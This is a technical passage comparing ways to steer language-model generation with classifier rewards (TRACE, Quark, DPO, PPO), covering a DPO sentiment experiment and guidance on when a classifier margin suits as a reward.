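Weng and colleagues took the PPO and Quark results from earlier papers, so small differences between rows mean little. They interpret perplexity below the untrained model's as a sign of repetitive text. There is good evidence of this for DPO, which also reduced the entropy of the continuations from 52.1 to 39.5, but little for PPO and Quark, whose continuations were almost as varied as before training. On the newer Gemma-2B, TRACE reduced the chance of toxic text from 23% to 2%, and DPO to 6%.

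After a one-time preparation for each generator, TRACE needs about ten seconds to learn a new attribute and makes generation about 10% slower. GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long as ordinary generation. TRACE can combine attributes by multiplying their probabilities. Weng and colleagues used this method to produce text that was both political and non-toxic.

### Training on the classifier's rankings

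Quark, a method from 2022, trains on the classifier's scores without a policy gradient. It samples texts, sorts them by reward into several equal-sized groups, and puts a special token in front of each text to mark its group. The generator learns what each group's texts look like through ordinary next-word prediction with a KL penalty. To get high-scoring text, the user starts generation with the token for the best group. Sorting discards the spacing between rewards, so a text with an extreme logit margin has no more influence than any other text in its group.

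Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs. The starting model $\rho_0$ writes two texts, the classifier determines the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$, and training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\rho_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\rho_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable relative to the loser than it was under the starting model. Training uses no sampling and no value network.

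The sentiment experiment by Rafailov and colleagues is still the clearest comparison of the two ways to use a classifier, though it is now mainly of historical interest. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to rank pairs of its continuations by their probability of being positive. Across 22 runs of several methods with different settings, they measured the classifier's reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier, normalised rewards and extra tuning.

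The result shows efficient optimisation of the classifier's score, since the classifier that ranked the pairs also measured success and no one read the reviews. It also shows that a ranking alone can be enough for this. But a ranking treats a pair with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.50 the same as one with 0.99 and 0.01. A designer can use the margin to discard near-ties before training. DPO's pairs also come from the starting model, so if all of its reviews are negative, the classifier can only choose the least negative ones. Policy-gradient training also has trouble when every review is negative, but once a good text appears, it can build on it by sampling more.

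### Where a margin is a reasonable choice

A margin suits properties that a few labels describe well and that no program can check, such as formality, reading level or topic. The classifier should be accurate on the generator's own texts, and the generator should already produce the target label fairly often. The reward also needs a separate term to preserve the content, and people have to read the results. Training is worthwhile when the generator will write very many texts for the same condition. Best-of-$n$ with the same classifier is simpler for a few thousand texts. Guided decoding avoids a new training run each time when conditions change from user to user.

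Subtracting the runner-up's score is most justified when the generator writes hints, facts or prompts for a frozen model that must choose among fixed options. Success then depends on which option scores highest, and the margin measures how far the model is from changing its answer. Computing the margin requires access to the option scores and a model that answers without reasoning first, which excludes many current systems.

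For mathematics and code, checking the answer or running tests gives a better reward than a classifier margin. For questions in other subjects that have short reference answers, the probability of the reference answer or a verifier model is a better fit. For advice, explanations and other long answers, a preference model or a rubric is the better starting point, because no small set of labels captures what readers want. In that case, a classifier margin should be at most one capped term in the reward, for a property such as tone.
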